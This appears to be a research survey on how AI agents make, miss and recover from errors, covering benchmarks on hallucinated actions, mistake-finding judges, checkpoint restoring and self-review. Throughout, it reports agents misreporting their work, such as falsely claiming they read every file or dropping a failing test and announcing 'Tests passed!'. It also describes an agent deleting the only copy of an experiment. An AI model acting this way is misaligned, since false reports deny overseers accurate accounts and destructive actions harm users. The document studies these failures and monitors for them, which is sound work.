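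Some runs also ended before the agents had a full chance to recover. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, which ended the run. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Who&When's human annotators attributed 21 of these 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator, most often the one that browses the web. More than half of the Magentic-One runs that Wang and colleagues annotated also ended with an answer that no agent had written.

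MIRAGE-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, is a better test of whether models use evidence, because it gives several models the same evidence and records what each does next. The researchers let agents work in simulated offices, websites and code repositories until a risky situation arose, such as a page that failed to change after a click. They kept only steps at which the context contained enough information for a correct decision. They saved everything the agent could see at each of these steps (its instructions, history and latest observation), then gave this snapshot to other models and asked for the next action. To get more cases, they had a language model, o4-mini, rewrite details in some snapshots.

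A frozen snapshot gives every model the same choice by removing the chance events that make two runs of the same task diverge. In one snapshot, the agent has asked a colleague for a list of people at a meeting, and the colleague asks which department organised it. The answer isn't in the context. DeepSeek's chat model replied that it was Engineering, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user. o4-mini also judged the actions as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. The table gives the share of hallucinated actions for three of the 13 models.

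| Situation at the frozen step | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is impossible | 45.7% | 59.3% | 55.7% |
| Someone asks a question the agent cannot answer | 37.1% | 32.3% | 45.3% |
| The agent has been repeating an action that doesn't work | 32.5% | 34.5% | 59.1% |
| The last action did not have the expected effect | 20.5% | 38.5% | 56.4% |
| The instructions are unclear or misleading | 20.3% | 34.8% | 43.5% |
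| Feedback shows that an earlier action was wrong | 18.5% | 31.1% | 37.1% |
| A pop-up appears | 15.0% | 0% | 0% |
| All snapshots | 29.0% | 33.9% | 44.2% |

The models hallucinated most when the task was impossible, often by clicking a button that wasn't there. They did better when the environment clearly reported that an earlier action had failed, though GPT-4o still ignored or misread such feedback in almost a third of cases. Small differences between models are unreliable because o4-mini's judgments matched those of human judges on only 76% of a sample of 160 actions. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers picked moments at which agents were likely to hallucinate, so the rates don't apply to ordinary steps. Each test also covered only a single moment, so it can't show whether the agent would have corrected itself one step later.

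In the runs Zhao and colleagues studied, visible error signals were about equally common in those that succeeded (74%) and those that failed (72%). But 92% of the successful runs responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of the failed ones. Acting on feedback probably helps, but this comparison exaggerates the effect. A successful run never locks in, so the agent has until the end to respond, whereas many failed runs locked in within a step or two of the error and before any signal appeared.

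Only 18% of the failing agents ended the run soon after lock-in, the point past which it could not be saved. Another 24% saw that something was wrong but misdiagnosed it, and spent a median of 21 more steps trying to fix the wrong thing. In 26% of failed runs the agent fabricated evidence of success, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after lock-in. They were therefore mostly a consequence of the failure, although they could hide it from whoever read the result.

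### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Another model could read an agent's trajectory and look for errors the agent missed. Liu and colleagues tested this with AgentHallu, a set of 693 trajectories, 443 of which contain a hallucination, defined broadly as an error that made the final answer wrong. They sorted the hallucinations into five categories and 14 subcategories, and asked 13 models to name the step responsible. The table shows the average accuracy of the five proprietary models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

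| Category | What goes wrong | Responsible step found |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The agent invents a fact while planning, or sets subgoals that don't fit the task | 26.9% |
| Retrieval | The agent searches for the wrong thing, finds false material, or summarises it wrongly | 34.6% |
| Reasoning | The agent draws a false conclusion or miscalculates | 54.9% |
| Human interaction | The user supplies incorrect information and the agent passes it on | 47.9% |
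| Tool use | The agent omits a tool it needs, picks a wrong one, gives it wrong inputs, or runs conflicting tools at once | 11.6% |
| All | | 35.7% |

Random guessing would find the step 8.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 41.1%, and the eight open models averaged 10.9%. Errors in tool use may be hardest to find because the judge has to work out what state the tools left things in, whereas it can check a calculation from the text alone. For three models that Liu and colleagues examined more closely, average accuracy fell from 29.9% on trajectories of up to five steps to 11.4% on those of 11 or more.

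GPT-5's accuracy as a judge rose from 32.7% to 42.7% when it was shown one step at a time and asked after each whether a hallucination had occurred, but this used more than three times as many tokens. These scores understate how well the models would do on a random sample of runs, because Liu and colleagues removed the easy cases by dropping every run on which four judge models agreed, and all four were among the 13 models they later tested.

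Newer judges still do poorly on longer runs. Rahman and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find the first mistake in trajectories that people had labelled. The highest accuracy was 26.8% in software engineering and 32.3% in command-line work, and accuracy again fell as trajectories got longer. The two studies used different trajectories, so comparing them doesn't show whether judges have improved. The labels aren't perfect, but pairs of annotators agreed on the mistake's location far more often than they would by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is full agreement).

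Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on about 1,900 labelled trajectories, and it located first mistakes better than the much larger judges did. When several agents had attempted the same Terminal-Bench task, the attempts Scout chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for attempts picked at random. Scout made these choices after the runs were over, so the gain doesn't show that it could interrupt a bad run in time.

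Zhao and colleagues tested whether a monitor could give a warning during a run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginning of each trajectory, without knowing the outcome, and judged whether the run had already locked in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in cases when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the requirements. It flagged fewer than one in ten failures before lock-in. The requirements helped because many errors look like sensible work to anyone who doesn't know what the task demands.

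### What restoring an earlier state can repair

Many harnesses save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state, and can restart the agent from one after someone finds an error. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, and in the other four it had already spread to information that several agents shared.

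Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint fails in the 56 runs because it removes the error but leaves its cause. If a manager gives an expert the wrong question, restoring the expert to its first step deletes the useless research, but the expert still has the wrong question and will start researching it again. Restoring doesn't fix a bad plan either. A checkpoint from after the planning stage contains the plan, and an agent restored to a point before that stage has the same model, the same instructions and no new reason to plan differently. Similarly, in Chu's experiments with summaries, deleting a false restriction helped successor agents less than telling them the true rule.

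The figure of 35 is Claude's judgement from reading the logs, and nobody has rerun the tasks. Language models vary from one attempt to the next, so some of the 56 agents might have made a better plan the second time. A harness could improve the odds by restoring the agent and adding a note on what went wrong, but this would require a correct diagnosis. Something must also detect when to restore a checkpoint. For each error, Wang and colleagues listed the controls that would have detected it and been able to act on it, and checkpoints met both conditions in only one run.

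Restoring an agent's memory from a checkpoint also doesn't undo its actions. In one of Rahman and colleagues' runs, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved because the project was built. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their trajectories. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible.

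Restoring an agent to an earlier point can cause new damage. If the agent makes a payment and the harness then restores it to a point before that, it has no memory of paying and may pay again. Ordinary software often prevents this by labelling each request so that the receiving service can reject duplicates. But a restored agent writes its request again, perhaps in slightly different words, and the service may treat it as new. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark called UndoBench, in which agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Such problems could hardly appear in their own sample, because in 92 of the 95 runs the agents changed nothing in any shared or outside system.

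### Why failed runs cannot give a recovery rate

An agent's reliability depends on how often it makes errors and how often it recovers from them, but a collection of failed runs cannot show the recovery rate.

Researchers can't tell how often an agent recovers from its errors without looking at successful runs as well as failed ones. Suppose two agents each do 100 runs and make one serious error in every run. One recovers in 90 runs and the other in 10. A researcher who collects only failures gets 10 runs from the better agent and 90 from the worse, and in all of them the agent failed to recover.

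Counting the errors that agents repaired within failed runs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that every run contains two errors, that the agent repairs each with probability $\rho$, and that the run succeeds only if it repairs both. Among the failed runs, the share of errors repaired is then

$$\frac{2\rho(1-\rho)}{2(1-\rho^2)} = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}$$

An agent that repairs 80% of its errors would appear to repair 44%, and even a nearly perfect agent would appear to repair only half.

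Studies that include successful runs can estimate how often agents recover from errors. Zhao and colleagues found that agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs, or about 433 runs. All 1,184 failed runs contained an error that the agent didn't overcome, so about 27% of the runs with an error succeeded. Rahman and colleagues report a similar figure: agents solved the task in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake. Both studies rely heavily on Terminal-Bench, so they don't confirm each other as strongly as studies using different benchmarks would.

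The rate also varies greatly with the kind of work. In software engineering, the agents Rahman and colleagues studied overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time. In command-line work, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because a failing test can expose an error the agent missed and a passing test confirms the repair. This is plausible, but the two sets of tasks also differed in difficulty and in the models that attempted them. Agents in general depended on such feedback, and without an error message or other outside sign, they noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

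Hu and colleagues measured recovery more directly. They rebuilt 2,250 states from their failed desktop runs, each between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake, and corrected any unrelated errors so that only one remained. An agent then took over, with the earlier history presented as its own and no warning of the error. The results include both successful and failed takeovers, so they can be used to calculate recovery rates. Across all the starting points, none of the six agents noticed the error more than 44.0% of the time, and none completed more than 25.5% of the tasks, even with three attempts at each.

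Skill at the tasks was a poor guide to how well a model noticed errors. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of a related set of desktop tasks when it started from scratch, but it noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. Training on examples of successful recovery raised the share of errors that a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, noticed from 19.9% to 35.2%. All of these errors had already caused a run to fail, so they are probably harder to notice than the average mistake. An estimate for ordinary work would also need takeovers from runs that eventually succeeded.

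## How often agents report work they did not do

An error that an agent doesn't correct may do little harm if the agent tells the user in its final report what went wrong or what remains undone. But several studies from 2026 found that agents often claim to have done work they didn't do.

An agent overclaims when it reports work it did not do. Readers can detect this from the agent's own record, whereas they usually need outside knowledge to detect a factual hallucination, such as an invented birthday. For example, an agent may report that it read 240 files when its tool calls show that it opened only one. This is an overclaim even if all the conclusions in its review are correct.

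### Files that agents never opened

OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues released in September 2026, tests whether agents accurately report how much of a set of files they reviewed. Its five tasks are to audit the security of a billing service, review a company's infrastructure settings, decide whether a payments service is ready for release, check a collection of mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's next few weeks of work. Each task involves 100 to 519 files, and the prompt asks the agent to explain the scope of its review. The tasks are long but feasible, with no broken tools or missing files.

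Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line tools, and four open models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. There were 1,140 runs in total.

A file counted as touched if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output, even as a search result. Under this lenient test, agents still left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

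A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the report from each incomplete review with the list of untouched files. It found that 52.8% of these reports falsely claimed full coverage, 27.5% didn't mention that files were missed, and 19.6% disclosed it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, misleading. The judge assessed each report eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of cases. Most of the differences between its verdicts were over whether a report had made a false claim or left out the missed files.

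| Model | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed full coverage | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |
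| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |

The last three columns are shares of the incomplete reviews. Grok-4.6 had the lowest share of false claims, but that overstates its honesty because two-thirds of its incomplete reviews did not mention the gap. All of Opus 5's incomplete reviews included a statement about coverage, and more than half of those statements were false.

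Some agents claimed to have done far more work than they had. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Other reports were misleading even though every sentence in them was true. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. Agents could also report their work honestly. Opus 5 read 74 proofs line by line, gave that number, and named a group of 113 unread proofs as the main gap in its review.

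These rates come from demanding reviews and probably overstate how often agents mislead in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues used large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for that model or for Anthropic's models in general.

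### What the false claims concealed

Each task contained one to four planted defects, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers. Reviews that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for reviews that touched every file. Reviews that merely failed to mention skipped files missed 42.0%.

Agents missed defects mostly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of the defects when all the relevant lines had reached their context, and 1.8% when they hadn't. Reviews that admitted a gap missed the most defects, 76.8%, partly because many of these reviews came from the proof task, where defects were hard to spot. But their readers knew the review was incomplete and could have someone check the rest.

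The different mix of tasks also affects the comparison between false claims and complete reviews, so the factor of 1.8 doesn't measure the effect of an overclaim alone.

Agents sometimes missed defects in work they had read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof to approve, it restated the faulty step in its correct form in some reports without noting the change. In those same reports, it claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The model may have recognised a familiar proof and described the version it expected.

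### Requiring or prohibiting subagents

Some agents can hand part of a job to subagents, which are copies of a model that work separately and report back. To test whether this helps, Smyth and colleagues ran three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models on the same tasks and told them either to use subagents or to do all the work alone. Each condition had 600 runs, and files that subagents opened counted as touched.

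| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Subagents made the reviews more thorough, and the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. But when a review was still incomplete, the model was even less likely to disclose this in its report than it was without subagents. This doesn't necessarily mean that delegating makes a model less honest, because the two sets of incomplete reviews differ. Many reviews that would have been incomplete without subagents were completed with them, so they dropped out of the comparison.

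A main agent that delegates work may also miss false reports from its subagents. If a subagent skips a file but reports that it read everything, the evidence is in the subagent's record, which the main agent may never see. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgment, in its documentation for Opus 5, that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The subagent's work therefore needs to be checked, since the main agent might not find the problem by rereading only its own context.

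### False reports in real coding sessions

Researchers designed the tasks in OverclaimBench. To study real work, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions that developers had recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They used GPT-5.4 to look for "misalignment episodes", in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second check removed poorly supported cases, leaving 16,118 episodes.

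In 22.58% of these episodes, or about 3,640, the agent had misreported the state of its own work. One developer asked the agent to check, item by item, that a task was finished. The agent replied that all ten parts were complete, but the developer immediately hit an error because a database column was missing.

The 22.58% is a share of episodes, not sessions. Even if each of the 3,640 episodes came from a different session, they would cover only about 18% of sessions. The true share of sessions with a false report could still be higher, because a report that nobody questioned doesn't count as an episode.

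False reports also made up a growing share of episodes over time, but they didn't necessarily become more common, because the total number of episodes per user message was falling. When Tang and colleagues analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the increase in share wasn't statistically significant in either group.

To find out how often ordinary reports contain false claims, researchers need a sample that doesn't depend on complaints. Yang, He and colleagues built one for *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (November 2026). They took one report from each of a random selection of sessions in SWE-chat, one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues had used. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more.

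A claim counted as unfaithful if the session's records contradicted it or did not fully support it. This category is broader than overclaims because it includes unsupported explanations of why a program failed. The sample provides little evidence about most models. Tang and colleagues report that Claude models wrote about 95% of the SWE-chat responses in their annotated data, which dates from January to April 2026.

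### The commonest kind of false claim and its cost

Yang and colleagues also categorized the errors in a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after users challenged them. The most common problem was overstated success, which appeared in 69.3% of the claims. Another 13.3% misreported an observation, such as a count or a test result, 12.4% gave a faulty technical explanation, and 8.3% credited work to the wrong file, version or source. Some claims had more than one problem. The proportions may differ among false claims that users never noticed.

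Agents that overstated their success had often done real work. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a code host and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the change the user wanted to update still had conflicts. In another, an agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check it relied on had tested the previous version. Passing tests and successful commands can make a false report more convincing.

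Correcting a claim took an average of 4.3 further turns by the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. A few long cases raised these averages, and the medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes. The times exclude waits for the user's next message, so they don't measure how much time the user lost.

Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these sessions, compared with 17.9% in a random sample from other sessions. The false reports may not explain the whole difference, because the software in many of these cases was also still broken.

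### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues used what they learned from the admitted claims to build FaithDetector, which automatically checks agents' reports. It uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims, compare each claim with the earlier record of the session, and give a verdict with supporting evidence. The researchers instructed the model to look for the kinds of mismatch they had found, such as a test result from a different version of the code.

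The researchers compared it with a simpler method that gave GPT-6 Astra the same records and asked the model to find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports.

| Method | Unfaithful claims found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 59.7% | 78.8% |
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |

FaithDetector's macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the simple request. Without guidance on what to look for, a capable model with access to the full record missed two in five unfaithful claims. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from their list of mismatches.

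FaithDetector still made some errors. In one case, it flagged an agent's claim that installing a package had created a file, because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim, since the installation had succeeded and normally creates that file. They judged the detector against their own labels, which they note may share errors with it. They also haven't tested whether developers make better decisions when they see its warnings.

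### Completion claims in longer projects

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) checked reports from coding agents that build or improve other agents. It compared each final report with the actions in the log, the files delivered and the feedback the agent had received. It did not count a report as false just because the product later failed hidden tests.

The records contradicted six of the 42 final reports on agents built from scratch and three of the 19 on agents improved towards a target score. All nine were among the 40 reports that claimed completion. The other 21 reports acknowledged partial completion or failure. In four of the six false reports on new agents, the builder said that its code worked or that it had verified the code, but it had never run the final version. In another, Qwen3.6 described a research agent as validated, with all its citations working, one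 round after receiving feedback that no citations matched.

The agents that coding agents had modified also made false claims when they ran. Each of 33 such agents ran on six test cases, and 13 reported at least one result that their own logs or data contradicted. One said it had applied a change exactly once when it hadn't applied it at all.

Newer models also report failed work as complete. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, November 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on software projects with five to 15 steps each. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no problems. Steps reported this way failed 57% of the time, not much below the 65% rate for all steps.

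The results varied widely between models. When Opus 5.5 reported a step complete without reservations, the step had failed 26% of the time, compared with 82% for Grok 4.7. Opus 5.5 named a shortcoming in 68% of its failed steps and Claude Fable 5.1 in 52%, and no other model did so in more than 37%.

A step counted as failed if it failed hidden tests, so many of these reports may have been honest mistakes. In one project, Fable 5.1 passed every public test but made a page layout error that those tests barely covered. Its report was wrong about the quality of the work, but the agent didn't necessarily claim to have done work it hadn't.

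### Why the percentages cannot be compared

The five studies divide different things by different totals.

| Study | Result | Share of what | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% | Incomplete file reviews | A false claim of full coverage, or no mention of the gap |
| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% | Randomly sampled reports | At least one claim that the records contradict or don't support |
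| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% | Episodes in which a developer objected | A misreport of the agent's own work |
| Wang, Qian and colleagues | 9 of 61 (15%) | Final reports by agents that built or optimised other agents | A completion claim that the records contradict |
| Zeng and colleagues | 52% | Steps that failed hidden tests | A report of completion that named no problem |

The two rates still aren't directly comparable when both are calculated from the same kind of total. Agents falsely claimed full coverage in 35.9% of all OverclaimBench runs, which is close to the 37.24% Yang and colleagues found in the FaithDetector test. But the OverclaimBench figure concerns one claim in each report, about which files the agent had read. The FaithDetector reports had an average of almost six checkable claims each, and one unfaithful claim was enough for a report to count. A report with more claims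 would therefore be more likely to count even if the agent were equally careful about each one.

The tasks and models differ too. OverclaimBench's long, tedious reviews give an agent many chances to skip something, while a developer's request may take only a few commands. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to run the same models on the same tasks and apply one definition to every report.

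### Carelessness, lost context or training

None of these studies establishes why agents overclaim, and their results can be explained without any intent to mislead. When a report contradicts the log, the agent had produced or received the contrary evidence, but it may not have used that evidence when it wrote the report.

The evidence may have dropped out of the agent's context by the time it reported, but this probably explains only some cases. The files for OverclaimBench's security audit would fill 3.5% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models, yet in one run Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files and claimed to have read the full source code. Tang and colleagues attributed 4.3% of all their episodes to lost context. The share could be higher among false reports, because they couldn't determine the cause of almost half of those.

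Lost context is an especially poor explanation for a false report when the agent has just discussed the problem. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that saw a test fail and correctly identified its own change as the cause. It then ran a smaller set of tests without the failing one, reported "Tests passed!" and submitted the work without mentioning the failure.

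Carelessness would explain why an agent overclaims even when the evidence is still in its context. The agent may write the kind of report that usually follows such a task without checking it against the log. This would fit the cases where agents approved proofs after silently correcting a faulty step, and a case in *AgentSWE* where GPT-5.5 described features from the fourth version of its work, although the third was delivered.

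If carelessness were the only cause of false reports, agents should sometimes leave out work they had done. All nine false reports in *AgentSWE* instead overstated the agent's work. This is weak evidence of a bias towards overclaiming, because a report that admits failure usually makes fewer claims that a log could contradict. OverclaimBench can't settle the question either, since its judge never examined reports from runs in which the agent touched every file.

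Training that rewards the appearance of success would explain a tendency to claim too much. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed such rewards for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench were still misleading. Learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it skipped part of a tedious one. Or something other than those rewards may cause the false reports.

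Carelessness and training may both contribute, because grading only the final report does little to train a model to check its log. An experiment could help separate the two by giving an agent an accurate list of the files it had opened, just before it writes its report. If the false claims disappeared, the agent had probably failed to consult its record. If it still claimed to have read everything, lost context and failure to look up the facts would both be poor explanations.

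## Whether making an agent review itself helps

A developer can require an agent to check its work for mistakes before finishing, but this helps only if the agent then succeeds at more tasks. Kaddour and colleagues' bug-finding prompt gave better estimates of whether a patch worked, which doesn't by itself fix the patch. In most tests, agents gained little from merely rereading their own text. Reviews that added new information, such as how a program behaves when run, look more promising.

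### What a review gains and loses

A review can repair wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right before the review, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and $f$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

$$r(1-a) - fa$$

Suppose a review corrects 20% of an agent's wrong answers but makes 10% of its right answers wrong. An agent that starts at 60% accuracy gains 8 points and loses 6, for a net gain of 2. An agent that starts at 80% has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to lose, so it gains 4 points and loses 8, for a net loss of 4.

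The gain is zero when $a = r/(r+f)$, which is 67% in this example. If the two rates stayed the same, repeated reviews would move every agent towards 67%, whether it started above or below. A developer therefore needs to know both rates, but a test of only wrong answers measures only the first.

### Reflexion and its critics

Two papers from 2023 seemed to disagree about whether language models can correct themselves. In *Reflexion*, Shinn and colleagues had an agent attempt a task, receive feedback such as a failed code test or a game score, write down what had gone wrong, and try again with that note in its memory. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Jie Huang and colleagues removed the outside feedback. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) summarises their result: without that feedback, models could not correct their own reasoning, and trying sometimes made it worse.

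The two results are compatible. If reliable feedback triggers a new attempt only after a failure, the agent never changes a right answer, so $f$ is zero and the review cannot lower accuracy. Without feedback, the model has to decide for itself which answers to change.

Reflexion also gives the agent more attempts. GPT-4o's score on ALFWorld's household tasks rose from 76% to 85% with Reflexion, but Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness* that the model could attempt each task up to five times, stopping when it succeeded. The extra attempts alone may explain some of the gain.

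*ReFlect* (Fan Huang, 2026) compared self-review with and without outside feedback on the same 300 problems, which ranged from olympiad mathematics to software repair. It tested two models from 2024, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They averaged 15.0% when they answered directly, 13.4% when they criticised and revised their answers without outside feedback, and 19.2% with Reflexion, which supplied feedback and allowed three attempts. Huang ran each method only once, so the 1.6-point drop without feedback could be chance.

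### The self-correction blind spot

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it doesn't know the right answer, or because it doesn't use what it knows. To separate these causes, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. For example, one model corrected a user who said that 1 + 1 is 3, but ended its turn without objecting when Tsui had inserted the same claim into its reply.

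Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's own}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a drop from 80% to 28% is a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models that don't reason before answering was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

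Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot. Tsui traces the difference to training data. In the ordinary instruction datasets Tsui examined, the typical example contained no phrases marking a change of mind, such as "wait" or "hold on", while the typical example written by a reasoning model contained dozens. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections cut its blind spot by 76%.

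Simply adding the word "Wait" after the error also reduced the blind spot, by 89.3% on average. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases without the word and 79.3% with it, compared with 89.4% in thinking mode. The models evidently already contained the information needed to correct these errors.

However, every test item contained an error, so these results measure only the repair rate $r$. A model that reconsiders whenever it reads "Wait" might also abandon right answers, which would raise $f$.

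The planted errors were also easier to correct than the errors models make themselves. When Tsui presented models with real errors they had left uncorrected, as if the user had made them, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. The other errors might reflect missing knowledge, so Tsui treats this range as a lower limit on the share the models could have corrected. The result suggests that presenting an agent's work as someone else's would repair some of its errors, but perhaps not many.

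The same asymmetry seems to affect agents that use tools. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that agents tested on a benchmark called ReflecTool-Bench were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising errors from outside.

### Reviewing in the same conversation

The simplest forced self-review is a checklist that the agent must fill in as it works. Huang tested one that interrupted the model every three steps and covered the state of the task, the consistency of its reasoning, its assumptions, its direction and its next decision. The same two 2024 models attempted 60 problems each in three ways: answering directly, working step by step, and working step by step with the checklist.

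The checklist version never beat either alternative on any of the six kinds of problem. It changed one of Qwen's 60 answers and none of Llama's. In an audit of 100 completed checklists, 90 contained a stock statement that everything was on track. Both $r$ and $f$ were therefore close to zero, but the review still caused problems. Llama fell into repetitive loops in 23% of its runs, and the extra text caused 25% of its runs to be cut off early.

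Huang tested only ten problems of each kind, which may have been too few to detect a modest benefit. Other tests in the same study suggest why any benefit would be small. Across several methods that relied on a language model's own judgement, the models accepted at least 76% of wrong answers. A reviewer can fix only the answers it rejects, so $r$ could not have exceeded 24% even if every revision had been perfect.

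Reviewing twice in the same conversation doesn't seem to help either. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work (programs, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), with five errors inserted into each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Planted errors found | Reported problems that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
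| First review, same conversation | The full history | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Second review, same conversation | The full history and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Fresh conversation with the request | The original request and the work | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Fresh conversation | Only the work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

F1 combines the two percentages before it into one score. The second review was worse than a fresh one by a statistically significant margin, although the two reviews' instructions also differed in language. Song suggests that the second pass adds new complaints instead of reconsidering the first ones.

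Even for the best reviewer, most of the reported problems did not match a planted error. Some may have been real flaws that nobody had planted. But if most were false alarms, an agent that acted on every one would often change work that was already right. Song measured only what the reviews found, so the experiment can't show whether acting on them would have improved the work.

### Reviewing in a fresh conversation

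A fresh conversation removes the history that might bias a reviewer, and Khullar and colleagues found that it also removes self-attribution bias. Song's results support this remedy less than they first seemed to. In the first version of the paper, a fresh review was significantly better than a single review in the original conversation. Song later excluded one same-conversation run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files. The remaining difference, 28.6% against 27.1%, could easily be chance.

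The design may also have hidden some of the benefit, because the errors were planted and didn't follow from the reasoning in the conversation. If a model made a mistake because of a false assumption, that assumption would still be there when it reviewed its work in the same conversation. Self-attribution bias also depended on the model having produced the work itself.

A second opinion can also come from a different model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gave the same 30 pieces of work to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to review. The models found partly different problems, and one fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude.

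That comparison doesn't show that the difference between the models mattered, because the pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may simply have been a good reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work. A developer choosing a second reviewer should therefore consider its skill as well as its independence.

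### Reviewing with new evidence

A reviewer in a fresh conversation may still see only the agent's text. It can learn more by running the program or, like FaithDetector, by comparing the agent's report with the session's records.

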